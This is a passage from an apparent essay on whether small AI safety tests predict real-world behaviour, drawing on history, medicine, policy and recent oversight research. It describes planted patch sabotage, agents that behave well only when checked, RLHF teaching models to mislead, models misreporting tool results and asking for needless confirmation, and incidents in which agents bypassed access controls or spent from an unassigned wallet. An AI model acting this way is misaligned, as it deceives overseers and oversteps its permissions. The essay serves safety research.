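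Given these results, using several benchmarks probably helped the August methods work on new tests. The results don't explain the failure on Sonnet 4, which may have had more to do with the model than with the test. The April winner had also done well on mathematics after a search on chat data alone, so a method optimized on one dataset can still work on others.

The change of model was also easier for the August methods than in the Sonnet 4 trial, where the model, the data and the training system all changed together. The August researchers used larger models of at most 14 billion parameters and kept the same kind of benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, and that the methods may stop working beyond that level. Success on a model 4.7 times larger does little to answer that concern, because both models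 are small.

Room for improvement may also matter. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose models that did poorly on the benchmarks and counted a method as carrying over if it beat the original model, while Sonnet 4 may have had less room to improve. The methods also did different jobs. The April method had to extract knowledge from a strong model through a poor teacher, while most of the August methods trained a model partly on its own answers to reduce a known bad habit. The production result is also a single trial of one method, and another method or a better way of asking for preferences might have succeeded.

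To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could repeat the April search with chat, mathematics and code scored together, then test the best method it finds on Sonnet 4. They could also test the August methods, unchanged, on a production model that was not used in the search. Neither study includes either experiment.

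## Small results in the past that did and did not carry over

Anthropic's agents found their methods only months ago, so it is too early to know how well those methods will work on much larger models. Researchers have had decades to try the methods from some older demonstrations on harder problems.

### Sixty Russian sentences

In January 1954 an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM computer in New York, and the machine printed idiomatic English translations. The demonstration covered just over 60 sentences, mostly about organic chemistry. The system used six rules and a vocabulary of about 250 word stems and endings.

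Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructs how the translation program worked. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, and rules selected one based on the code numbers on neighboring entries. For example, the program translated the stem *ugl-* as "angle" if the ending was *-a* and as "coal" if it was *-ya*. Other rules swapped two neighboring words or left a word out.

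Léon Dostert, who led the project for Georgetown University, told reporters that machine translation in important fields might be a fact in "five, perhaps three, years". He guessed that scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as 100 rules, according to Chemical & Engineering News (1954). Another report gave his estimate as 100 rules for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary and about 17 times its number of rules. The number of possible pairs of neighboring words grows with the square of the vocabulary, so there would have been 6,400 times as many pairs. One grammar rule can cover many pairs, so the forecast wasn't absurd, but the demonstration had not tested how many pairs would need their own rules.

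The system did well because its developers had designed the sentences and the rules to fit each other. The sentences included no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The dictionary stored whole verb forms such as "is determined", which avoided the problem of Russian verb endings. The developers wrote entries and codes specially for about 20 sentences on other topics, such as law and military affairs, and these sentences impressed reporters most. Hutchins does not call the demonstration a fraud, since the program did produce the translations. It could also have translated more chemistry sentences if they followed the same patterns.

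Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956. Its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months, then abandoned it. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies funding such work. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reports that when the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people still had to correct the output. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. Other systems had similar trouble. In one test with physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

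ALPAC printed samples from four recent systems beside sentences from 1954 and pointed out that the 1954 sentences were more readable. It called early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". By then the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, still wanted the government to fund language research, but on a large scale, because small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive". Nelson (1967) reported that only a few American institutions had machine-translation projects.

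Hutchins considers ALPAC's comparison invalid because the 1954 system was a showcase for a few chosen sentences, while the later ones attempted general text. He is right that the comparison doesn't show translation systems getting worse, but it does show that the quality of the 1954 output did not predict how the approach would do on text its developers had not chosen. Similarly, if the maker of the coding agent had written the agent's instructions around the 200 tickets, the results on those tickets would not predict how the agent would do on others.

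### A table-top world

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about colored blocks on a table. It moved the blocks with a robot arm, answered questions about what it had done, and asked for clarification when a command was ambiguous. *SHRDLU the Robot*, a short online description, explains that the arm, the table and the blocks were all simulated.

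SHRDLU was the best known of several programs that worked in "micro-worlds", small artificial settings with few objects. Researchers hoped to make these settings more realistic and combine them until they approached the everyday world. Some also thought SHRDLU might revive machine translation.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to review AI research. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he admired SHRDLU but did not expect its methods to extend much further. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about blocks. The program could settle ambiguities by formal proof because its setting was so limited, and Lighthill thought a wider range of topics would make this impossible.

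Lighthill's main reason was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as the number of items rises. Three labeled blocks can be stacked on a table in 13 arrangements, 10 blocks in about 59 million, and 20 in about 3 × 10²⁰. Solving a three-block problem by trying every arrangement is therefore no evidence that the same method would work with 20. According to Lighthill, programs avoided this problem only when people built in a great deal of knowledge about the particular task, and that knowledge was of little use elsewhere.

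In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his co-author raise a different objection, that micro-worlds are not small pieces of the everyday world. The worlds of business and theater, for example, make sense only to people who share a background of common human concerns and skills. Micro-worlds leave this background out, so combining many of them would not supply it. On this view, faster computers would not have made SHRDLU's approach work in the everyday world. Winograd himself came to doubt that anyone could write down the common sense such programs lacked.

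Lighthill's review badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that much of their work was aimed at reducing it. He defended small domains such as chess as useful for studying how problem-solving works, much as biologists study fruit flies. But he complained that AI had a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and reports it without explaining how the program did it. A small demonstration reported that way gives readers little basis for judging whether the result will hold in a larger setting.

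### Failures that did not last

Some of Lighthill's other verdicts show how quickly a failure can become outdated. In 1972 he wrote that machine recognition of handwriting seemed completely out of reach, and that the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs. McCarthy had bet £250 that they would improve by 1978, and he lost. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, mainly by searching some 200 million positions a second. Chess programs still faced the combinatorial explosion. If a program must consider about six replies at each turn, running a million times faster lets it look only about eight moves further ahead, counting both players' moves, but that turned out to be enough for chess.

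Neural networks succeeded at recognizing handwriting after many researchers had dismissed the approach. Perceptrons, an early type of neural network, learned to classify simple patterns in the 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the tasks became harder. They also proved that single-layer networks could not do certain tasks, such as telling whether a pattern has an odd or even number of points, without becoming absurdly large. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that the proofs did not apply to networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgment" that extra layers would not help, but most of the field treated the question as settled.

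In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had about 10,000 parameters and learned from about 7,300 images. It misread 5% of new images. Later versions read bank checks commercially. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained another convolutional network, with 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from its top five guesses for 15% of test photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up in that year's competition.

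The main idea carried over from digits to photographs because a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it can recognize a shape wherever it appears. The developers of the 1954 translation system had no comparable reason to expect their codes to suit other sentences. Still, showing what convolutional networks could do with photographs took 23 years and a network about 6,000 times as large. Someone who tried in 1995 would probably have concluded that the idea did not scale. The networks also succeeded only on ordinary images, as the failed defenses against adversarial examples showed.

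A failure to scale is evidence about a method as used with the computers, data and models of its time. Machine translation is now routine, but it relies on systems that learn from large amounts of text, so the hand-written rules of the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration still count as a dead end. Minsky and Papert's proofs about single-layer perceptrons are also still correct. An oversight scheme that failed because its overseer was GPT-3.5 is worth testing again with a better model, but one that failed because no overseer could have had the necessary information probably is not.

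### Learning from human preferences

Learning from human preferences is probably the most successful safety method to come out of toy experiments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train agents on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down as a formula.

A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *R* that predicted these choices:

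P(person prefers clip A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*_A − *R*_B))

Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to earn a high score, while the person kept comparing new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On other simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Results on Atari games were mixed. In one game, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game were hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues claimed that their method needed little enough human feedback to be practical for the most advanced reinforcement learning systems of the time.

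In 2019 a team at OpenAI applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, and the resulting summaries were mostly sentences copied from the original text. A year later, another OpenAI team used closer quality control and larger models, and people preferred the models' summaries to ones written by humans. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the method on a wide range of requests in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3 without this training, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used much the same training.

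The method depends on people finding it easier to compare two results than to specify or produce a good one, and this is true of both summaries and backflips. The 2017 experiment also included the part most likely to fail, because real people made the comparisons, whereas a network acted as the judge in the debate game with digits. When the first attempt with language went badly, the researchers were able to notice and change the procedure before trying anything larger.

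The ability to produce work that people prefer carried over, but so did a weakness that the toy experiment had already shown. OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 results described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Preference training made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems, but it did not make the model clearly better at either task.

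### Conservative agency, from grids to coding agents

Researchers have more recently applied another safety idea, conservative agency, to language models. It means designing an agent to avoid large side effects, even when nobody has listed the effects to avoid. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a version called attainable utility preservation. Their agents moved around small grids, where a careless agent might push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out. Each agent had several auxiliary goals besides its main one, and was penalized for any action that changed how well it could achieve them. Pushing the box into the corner would change the agent's ability to achieve many of these goals, so it went around the box. Turner and colleagues later tested the idea in a larger simulated game.

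Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty for language-model agents. The agent proposes several actions, including a cautious baseline such as doing nothing. Overseers score each action, and the system picks the action *a* with the highest value of

*U*(*a*) − λ × (|*q*₁(*a*) − *q*₁(baseline)| + |*q*₂(*a*) − *q*₂(baseline)| + …)

Here *U* is the agent's own rating of the action, each *q* is one overseer's score, and λ sets how cautious the system is. The developer chooses a target rate of harmful actions, α. After every action, λ rises if the action did harm and falls slightly if it did not:

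new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

η sets the size of the adjustment. If λ becomes high enough, the system always chooses the baseline, which by assumption does no harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm therefore cannot exceed α, whatever situations the agent meets. The rate can be somewhat higher in a short run. For example, if λ starts at 0, η is 0.3 and the system always chooses the baseline once λ reaches 3, the rate over 300 actions can be at most α plus 3.7 percentage points.

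The formula resembles the one from the grids, where *q* measured what the agent would still be able to achieve. In the new version, *q* can be any score, such as a small model's rating of a piece of code, so the earlier evidence that the penalty prevents side effects does not apply directly.

The main experiment used 300 real software issues. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal patch, a moderate one and a thorough one. About half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, and each copy also saw four random files from the project. The minimal patch served as the baseline.

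For comparison, the last column of the table gives a calculation of what a system without overseers would solve if it chose the thorough patch on a random share of issues and the minimal patch on the rest. The share is set to give the same rate of sabotage.

| Target for sabotage | Sabotaged patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal patch every time | 0% | 12.0% | – |
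| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Thorough patch every time | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The rate of sabotage stayed close to the target, as the proof predicts. But the system solved only one to four more issues out of 300 than the random mix would have. If sabotage did not affect whether a patch solved its issue, a perfect overseer could have solved about 20% of the issues with no sabotage by accepting every clean thorough patch. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adjusting λ works, but weak evidence that the small models could recognize sabotage. Overman and Bayati report that the rate also stayed near the target with a single overseer, which suggests that the adjustment was mainly responsible. The overseers' scores may matter more when conditions change. When the researchers raised the frequency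 of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through, the system stayed within about 2 points of its target, while a simpler voting scheme went far above it.

The adjustment worked because the experimenters told the system after each choice whether the patch contained a planted flaw. In real use, a well-hidden flaw might go unnoticed for months, and the system would count the patch as safe and become less cautious. If people found only half the flaws, holding the known rate at 5% would mean a true rate of about 10%. Overman and Bayati extend the proof to reports that are late, or wrong in either direction equally often, but this does not cover missed flaws, which always make patches look safer than they are. The experiment also guaranteed that the minimal patch was clean. A deceptive agent might sabotage the minimal patch too, so a developer worried about this would need a baseline that the agent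 did not write.

The second experiment used two text adventure games, each with ten runs of 100 steps. A language model classified which actions were ethical violations. In one game, an agent left to itself committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the average game score fell from 54 to 49, a difference within the variation between runs.

Tests of conservative agency have moved from grids to short coding tasks and games, but these are still toy demonstrations. The coding agent had at most 12 turns per patch and did not adapt its sabotage to the overseers. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that testing with planted sabotage cannot replace measurement in real use, and that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A target of one harmful step in 1,000 would still allow two in every 2,000-step run on the maker's servers.

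### From animals to patients

People remember the cases so far because of how they turned out, so the cases can suggest why small results do or don't carry over, but not how often they do. Estimating the rate requires a list of small results not selected by outcome, and medicine comes closer to having one than AI does.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation…*, followed 367 therapies tested in animals. For 281 of them, at least ten years had passed since the first animal study.

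| Stage | Share of the 281 therapies |
|---|---|
| Any study in humans | 50% |
| A randomized controlled trial | 40% |
| Regulatory approval | 5% |

The 5% is about 14 of the 281 therapies. If the 281 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But they came from published reviews, and 166 were for circulatory diseases, including stroke, where only about 1% won approval. If the disease groups do not overlap, the rate for all other diseases was about 11%. For cancer it was 20%, but only three of 15 therapies.

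Half of the therapies never reached a human study, perhaps because nobody would pay for one, so the 5% figure doesn't mean that the other 95% failed in people. About one in eight of those that reached a randomized trial won approval. Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people. That figure compares the share of animal studies that were positive with the share of human studies that were positive, and covers only therapies with at least five animal studies. It doesn't mean that 86% of therapies that worked in animals also worked in people, and many of the positive human studies may have been small, early ones.

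The success rate can change greatly with the definition of success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 drugs for acute injuries that had gone from rodents to human trials. Only three (3.6%) were new drugs that won approval for the injury they were tested on. Another four won approval for that injury with some qualification, such as belonging to an established class of drugs, and 29 won approval for something else. Counting all 36 as successes would raise the rate to 43%. Anyone counting successful AI safety methods would face the same choice, since preference learning succeeded in making models useful but only partly in making them honest.

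Animal results fail to carry over to people for reasons that resemble several that apply to AI. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect because rodents do not carry the virus that causes it. A toy demonstration can likewise miss a danger if its setting lacks the trigger. Poor methods also exaggerate results. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 review that favors replacing animal experiments, cites several reappraisals in which more rigorous studies tended to find smaller effects.

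These counts show that a field can produce promising small results for decades while few of them lead to an approved treatment. They don't give us a success rate for oversight schemes, because the differences between mice and people have no exact counterpart in software, and drug approval also depends on cost and side effects. Developers can also often revise an oversight scheme and test it again within weeks, while the approved therapies typically took about ten years from the first animal study. Still, a maker who started at 5% confidence instead of 30% would reach only about 6% after 200 clean tickets.

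### Nudges in journals and in government

Research on public policy shows how much selective publication can exaggerate small results. A nudge is a small change in how an organization presents a choice, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two large "nudge units" working with American government agencies. The government trials covered about 23 million people, and the nudge units had kept records of every trial, published or not.

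| | Academic papers | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the share of people who took the desired action | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Rise relative to people who received no nudge | 33% | 8% |

The gap is about sixfold in percentage points and fourfold in relative terms. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the percentage-point gap, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. By that estimate, the academic average would have been around 3.6 points without selective publication.

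A small study has to find a large effect for the result to stand out from chance. Suppose every nudge really raises participation by 1.4 points, each study has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3 points, and journals publish only clearly positive results. Journals would then publish only results of about 5.9 points or more, and those results would average about 7.2. If larger studies reduced the standard error to 0.4 points, the published average would be about 1.5.

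The comparison does not follow the same nudges from small trials to large ones, so it doesn't show that a nudge loses five-sixths of its effect when a government adopts it. It also measures effect size, while the medical counts measure how many therapies succeeded. The government nudges did work on average, but much less than the journal results suggested.

Selective publication could exaggerate the results of oversight schemes in the same way, even if every published paper is accurate. Researchers could measure this bias in public policy because the nudge units kept complete records. Oversight researchers could keep similar records by listing every trial before it starts and reporting all the results.

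## Measuring how well small tests predict real use

Past cases suggest that small results often fail to carry over, but the maker of the coding agent can't tell from them whether its own 200 tickets predict anything about how the agent will behave on the servers. For that, it would need to know whether the tickets resemble server work in the ways that affect safety. It can identify those ways only by studying how agents fail on servers, and if it could do that safely, it would have little need for the tickets.

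The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about inferences from laboratory animals to people and from pilot programs to whole populations. One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this rule favors people who know little about either setting, because they are aware of few differences.

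Steel himself proposes comparative process tracing, which means comparing only the stages of a process where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxin, a mold poison that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who ate it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Researchers instead compared how the three species break the poison down. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless much more effectively than rats or humans did. Researchers could therefore conclude, without tracing the whole process in people, that rats were the better guide to humans.

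The most useful stage to compare is a bottleneck, a late stage that every effect must pass through. For the coding agent, the engineer's review is a bottleneck if no command takes effect without it. The maker could insert dangerous commands into recordings of past server work and count how many the engineer catches, without knowing all the reasons an agent might issue one. If the agent can get around the review or switch it off, the review is no longer a bottleneck and the comparison is much less useful.

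Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that the method helps much with predictions. People had been eating aflatoxin for years, so researchers were explaining cancers that had already occurred. A charity that plans to hand out free mosquito nets in a new region has no such data. If people there would use the nets for fishing, the charity can't learn this from the region's health records, because nobody there has had a net. Khosrowi suggests looking for other evidence, for example by asking local people what they would do with a net or testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes. The maker can test parts of the process in a similar way, but the agent's statements about what it would do are weak evidence. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) praises Steel's analysis as the best so far but suggests that some extrapolations may be possible without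 tracing any process.

### Moving a result by reweighting

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out what researchers must know about two settings before applying a result from one to the other. They call a result transportable if researchers can calculate it for the target setting using experiments in the study setting and observations, but no experiments, in the target. To check whether a result is transportable, researchers draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that might differ between the settings. They assume that any unmarked mechanism works the same way in both, and if they mark all of them, they can't transfer any results.

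Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, then:

effect in New York = sum over all ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

The same calculation works for the coding agent. Suppose the maker runs a larger trial of 10,000 tickets and finds that the agent is much less safe when it lacks a permission it needs.

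| | Has the permissions | Lacks a permission | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Tickets with an unsafe act | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Rate | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% |
| Share of server jobs | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The estimate for server jobs is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2%, or 0.86%, about three times the rate on tickets. The maker can use old records to count how often server jobs lack a permission, so this part of the estimate doesn't require running an agent on the servers first.

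The estimate is right only if the agent is as safe on each kind of server job as on the same kind of ticket. Pearl and Bareinboim also describe cases in which reweighting by an observed difference gives the wrong answer. Suppose the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their ages, and those skills differ between the two cities. The result may need adjusting if they differ because New Yorkers are older, but not if New Yorkers of the same age simply learn the language sooner. The recorded data look the same either way. The maker would face this problem if it reweighted by the length of the written request, since server requests might be longer because the jobs are harder or because the server staff write more.

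Reweighting is also difficult when the treatment changes the variable used for reweighting. An agent might do a job in a way that requires permissions a human operator never needed. The 40% in the table should then be the share of jobs on which this agent would lack a permission, and records of human work may not show it.

Khosrowi adds that reweighting corrects for differences in how common something is, but not for differences in how it works. Extra tutoring might help pupils in one school system and harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. To rule this out, researchers would have to study tutoring in the second system, which is what they hoped to avoid by extrapolating from the first. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method depends on outside knowledge of which mechanisms are the same. They observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public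 and make assumptions in private", and the advantage of their method is that it forces people to state what they assume.

### A graded series of tests

The maker could also test the agent in stages. Level 1 might be the 20-step tickets. Level 2 might be 200-step jobs on a copy of the servers, with engineers auditing each job line by line afterwards. Level 3 might be 2,000-step stretches on the live servers. The maker would use the level 1 results to predict the level 2 results, write the prediction down, and then run level 2. The size of the error would show how far to trust the same method for predicting level 3.

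Suppose the agent commits one unsafe act per 1,000 tickets. If the risk per step is constant, 500 jobs at level 2 should contain about 5 unsafe acts. The auditors find 15, so the risk per step has tripled. From the tickets alone, the maker would have expected 0.1 unsafe acts per stretch at level 3. The maker should now expect 0.3 if the risk per step stays at its level 2 value, and 0.9 if it triples again.

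Kordi and colleagues' results on training with easy questions suggest that small increases in difficulty are safer than large ones. But even a series of tests that get harder in small steps can miss a danger that starts only above the highest level tested, such as a fault that appears after a week of unattended work.

The method fails if the agent manipulates the evidence. People can check the work at levels 1 and 2 but not all of it at level 3. A deceptive agent that behaves well wherever people can check would make the maker's forecasts accurate at level 2 and badly wrong at level 3. Adding more levels that people can check would not help, because the agent would behave well at those too, and the accurate forecasts would increase the maker's misplaced confidence.

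Something similar can happen without deception if training on human approval teaches an agent to do what looks good to reviewers. On tasks the reviewers can judge competently, looking good to them is the same as doing good work, so results on those tasks can't show which one the agent learned. A partial remedy is sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise the agent and experts who were kept out of the process then audit its work. The audit would expose an agent that had learned to please its reviewers, but perhaps not one that suspected an expert would check its work later.

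### Correlating simulated and real performance

Roboticists can often measure directly how well a simulator predicts reality, because a robot that bumps into a wall does little harm. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues built a virtual copy of a laboratory from a 3D scan, then had nine navigation programs try to reach a given point in both the copy and the real laboratory. They calculated the correlation between the simulated and real results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

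With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. This was mainly because simulated robots could slide along walls they hit, which the programs had learned to use as a shortcut, while real robots got stuck. After the researchers adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. With only nine programs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97, and adjusting the simulator to suit those same programs probably inflated the result. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), Xuanlin Li and colleagues also found strong correlations, this time for robot arms handling objects. Their programs had learned from real robots, so they could not have picked up the simulator's quirks.

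A high correlation means that the simulator ranks programs well, but it doesn't give the real failure rate. If three programs succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation and 45%, 40% and 35% in reality, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated success rate is twice the real one. Such a simulator is good enough for choosing among programs but not for deciding whether any of them is safe to release.

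The maker could run retired agents on the 200 tickets and check how well their scores correlate with their known records on the servers. If every agent passes every ticket, there is no correlation to calculate. Even if the correlation is high, the maker still has to assume that the new agent resembles the old ones. A more capable agent might find a shortcut in the tickets that the retired agents missed.

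### Replaying recent traffic

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use. It adds that such testing has become harder to do reliably because models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them.

OpenAI published an attempt to narrow this gap in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

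1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a grading model count the known kinds, and use the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

The test cases come from the target deployment, where an earlier model has already been doing the same job, so nobody has to list the ways a test differs from real use.

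The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts about six weeks later, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These new forecasts are the main ones, and they were blind even though the team finished them after the release. The table shows some of them as rates per 100,000 replies.

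| Misbehavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
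| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most forecasts for the three later releases were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the actual rates was 0.91. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for the calculator trick, was too low by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses a fixed set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction 12 times out of 13 and the fixed prompts 7 times. The second method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this method for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds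 whose rate had changed by at least half, and for 3 of the other 9. The simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Much of this looks fixable, and the team says it has since corrected a mismatch in how it generated the replies.

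### The trouble with simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chats because they run commands and send requests whose results depend on the state of other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the result of each command. They tried this on about 120,000 runs of coding agents used by OpenAI staff.

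To measure realism, researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past results of similar commands, and read-only copies of network services.

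A simulation can look real to GPT-5.4 and still produce the wrong rate of misbehavior. Unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave, so a simulator that left out a few rare failures could look convincing and make an agent seem much safer than it is. The original run is also less useful when the new agent takes a different path. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work in the simulation, its rates of misbehavior were encouragingly similar to the real ones. But that is an easier test than forecasting a new agent's behavior, and the paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 without the outcomes.

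Replayed chats have the advantage of being hard to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the cases in traditional evaluations.

The method is still unlikely to catch very rare failures. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The method also can't test situations that never came up in earlier conversations, such as those created by a new tool. The maker of the coding agent has no server traffic from an earlier agent to replay. It could use records of human operators, but the agent might get into situations the operators never faced, and a test of its next reply is weak evidence of how it will behave in the third week of a run.

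### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They used 100,000 conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They were right about which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

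In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. About 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, close enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one but not much more. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it is least useful for the kind of system the maker wants to release.

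Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge the replies of 15 models from four companies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the auditing tool used in the study of ten alignment failures, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that extends to serious misbehavior, or whether Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common, minor faults even though its scenarios target serious ones. If the second explanation is right, a good overall Petri score is weaker evidence about rare and serious misbehavior than it appears.

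### Incident reports without a count of runs

Incidents involving real systems give us knowledge about real use that no small test can. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In one, an agent got around access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. In another, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made a payment from it.

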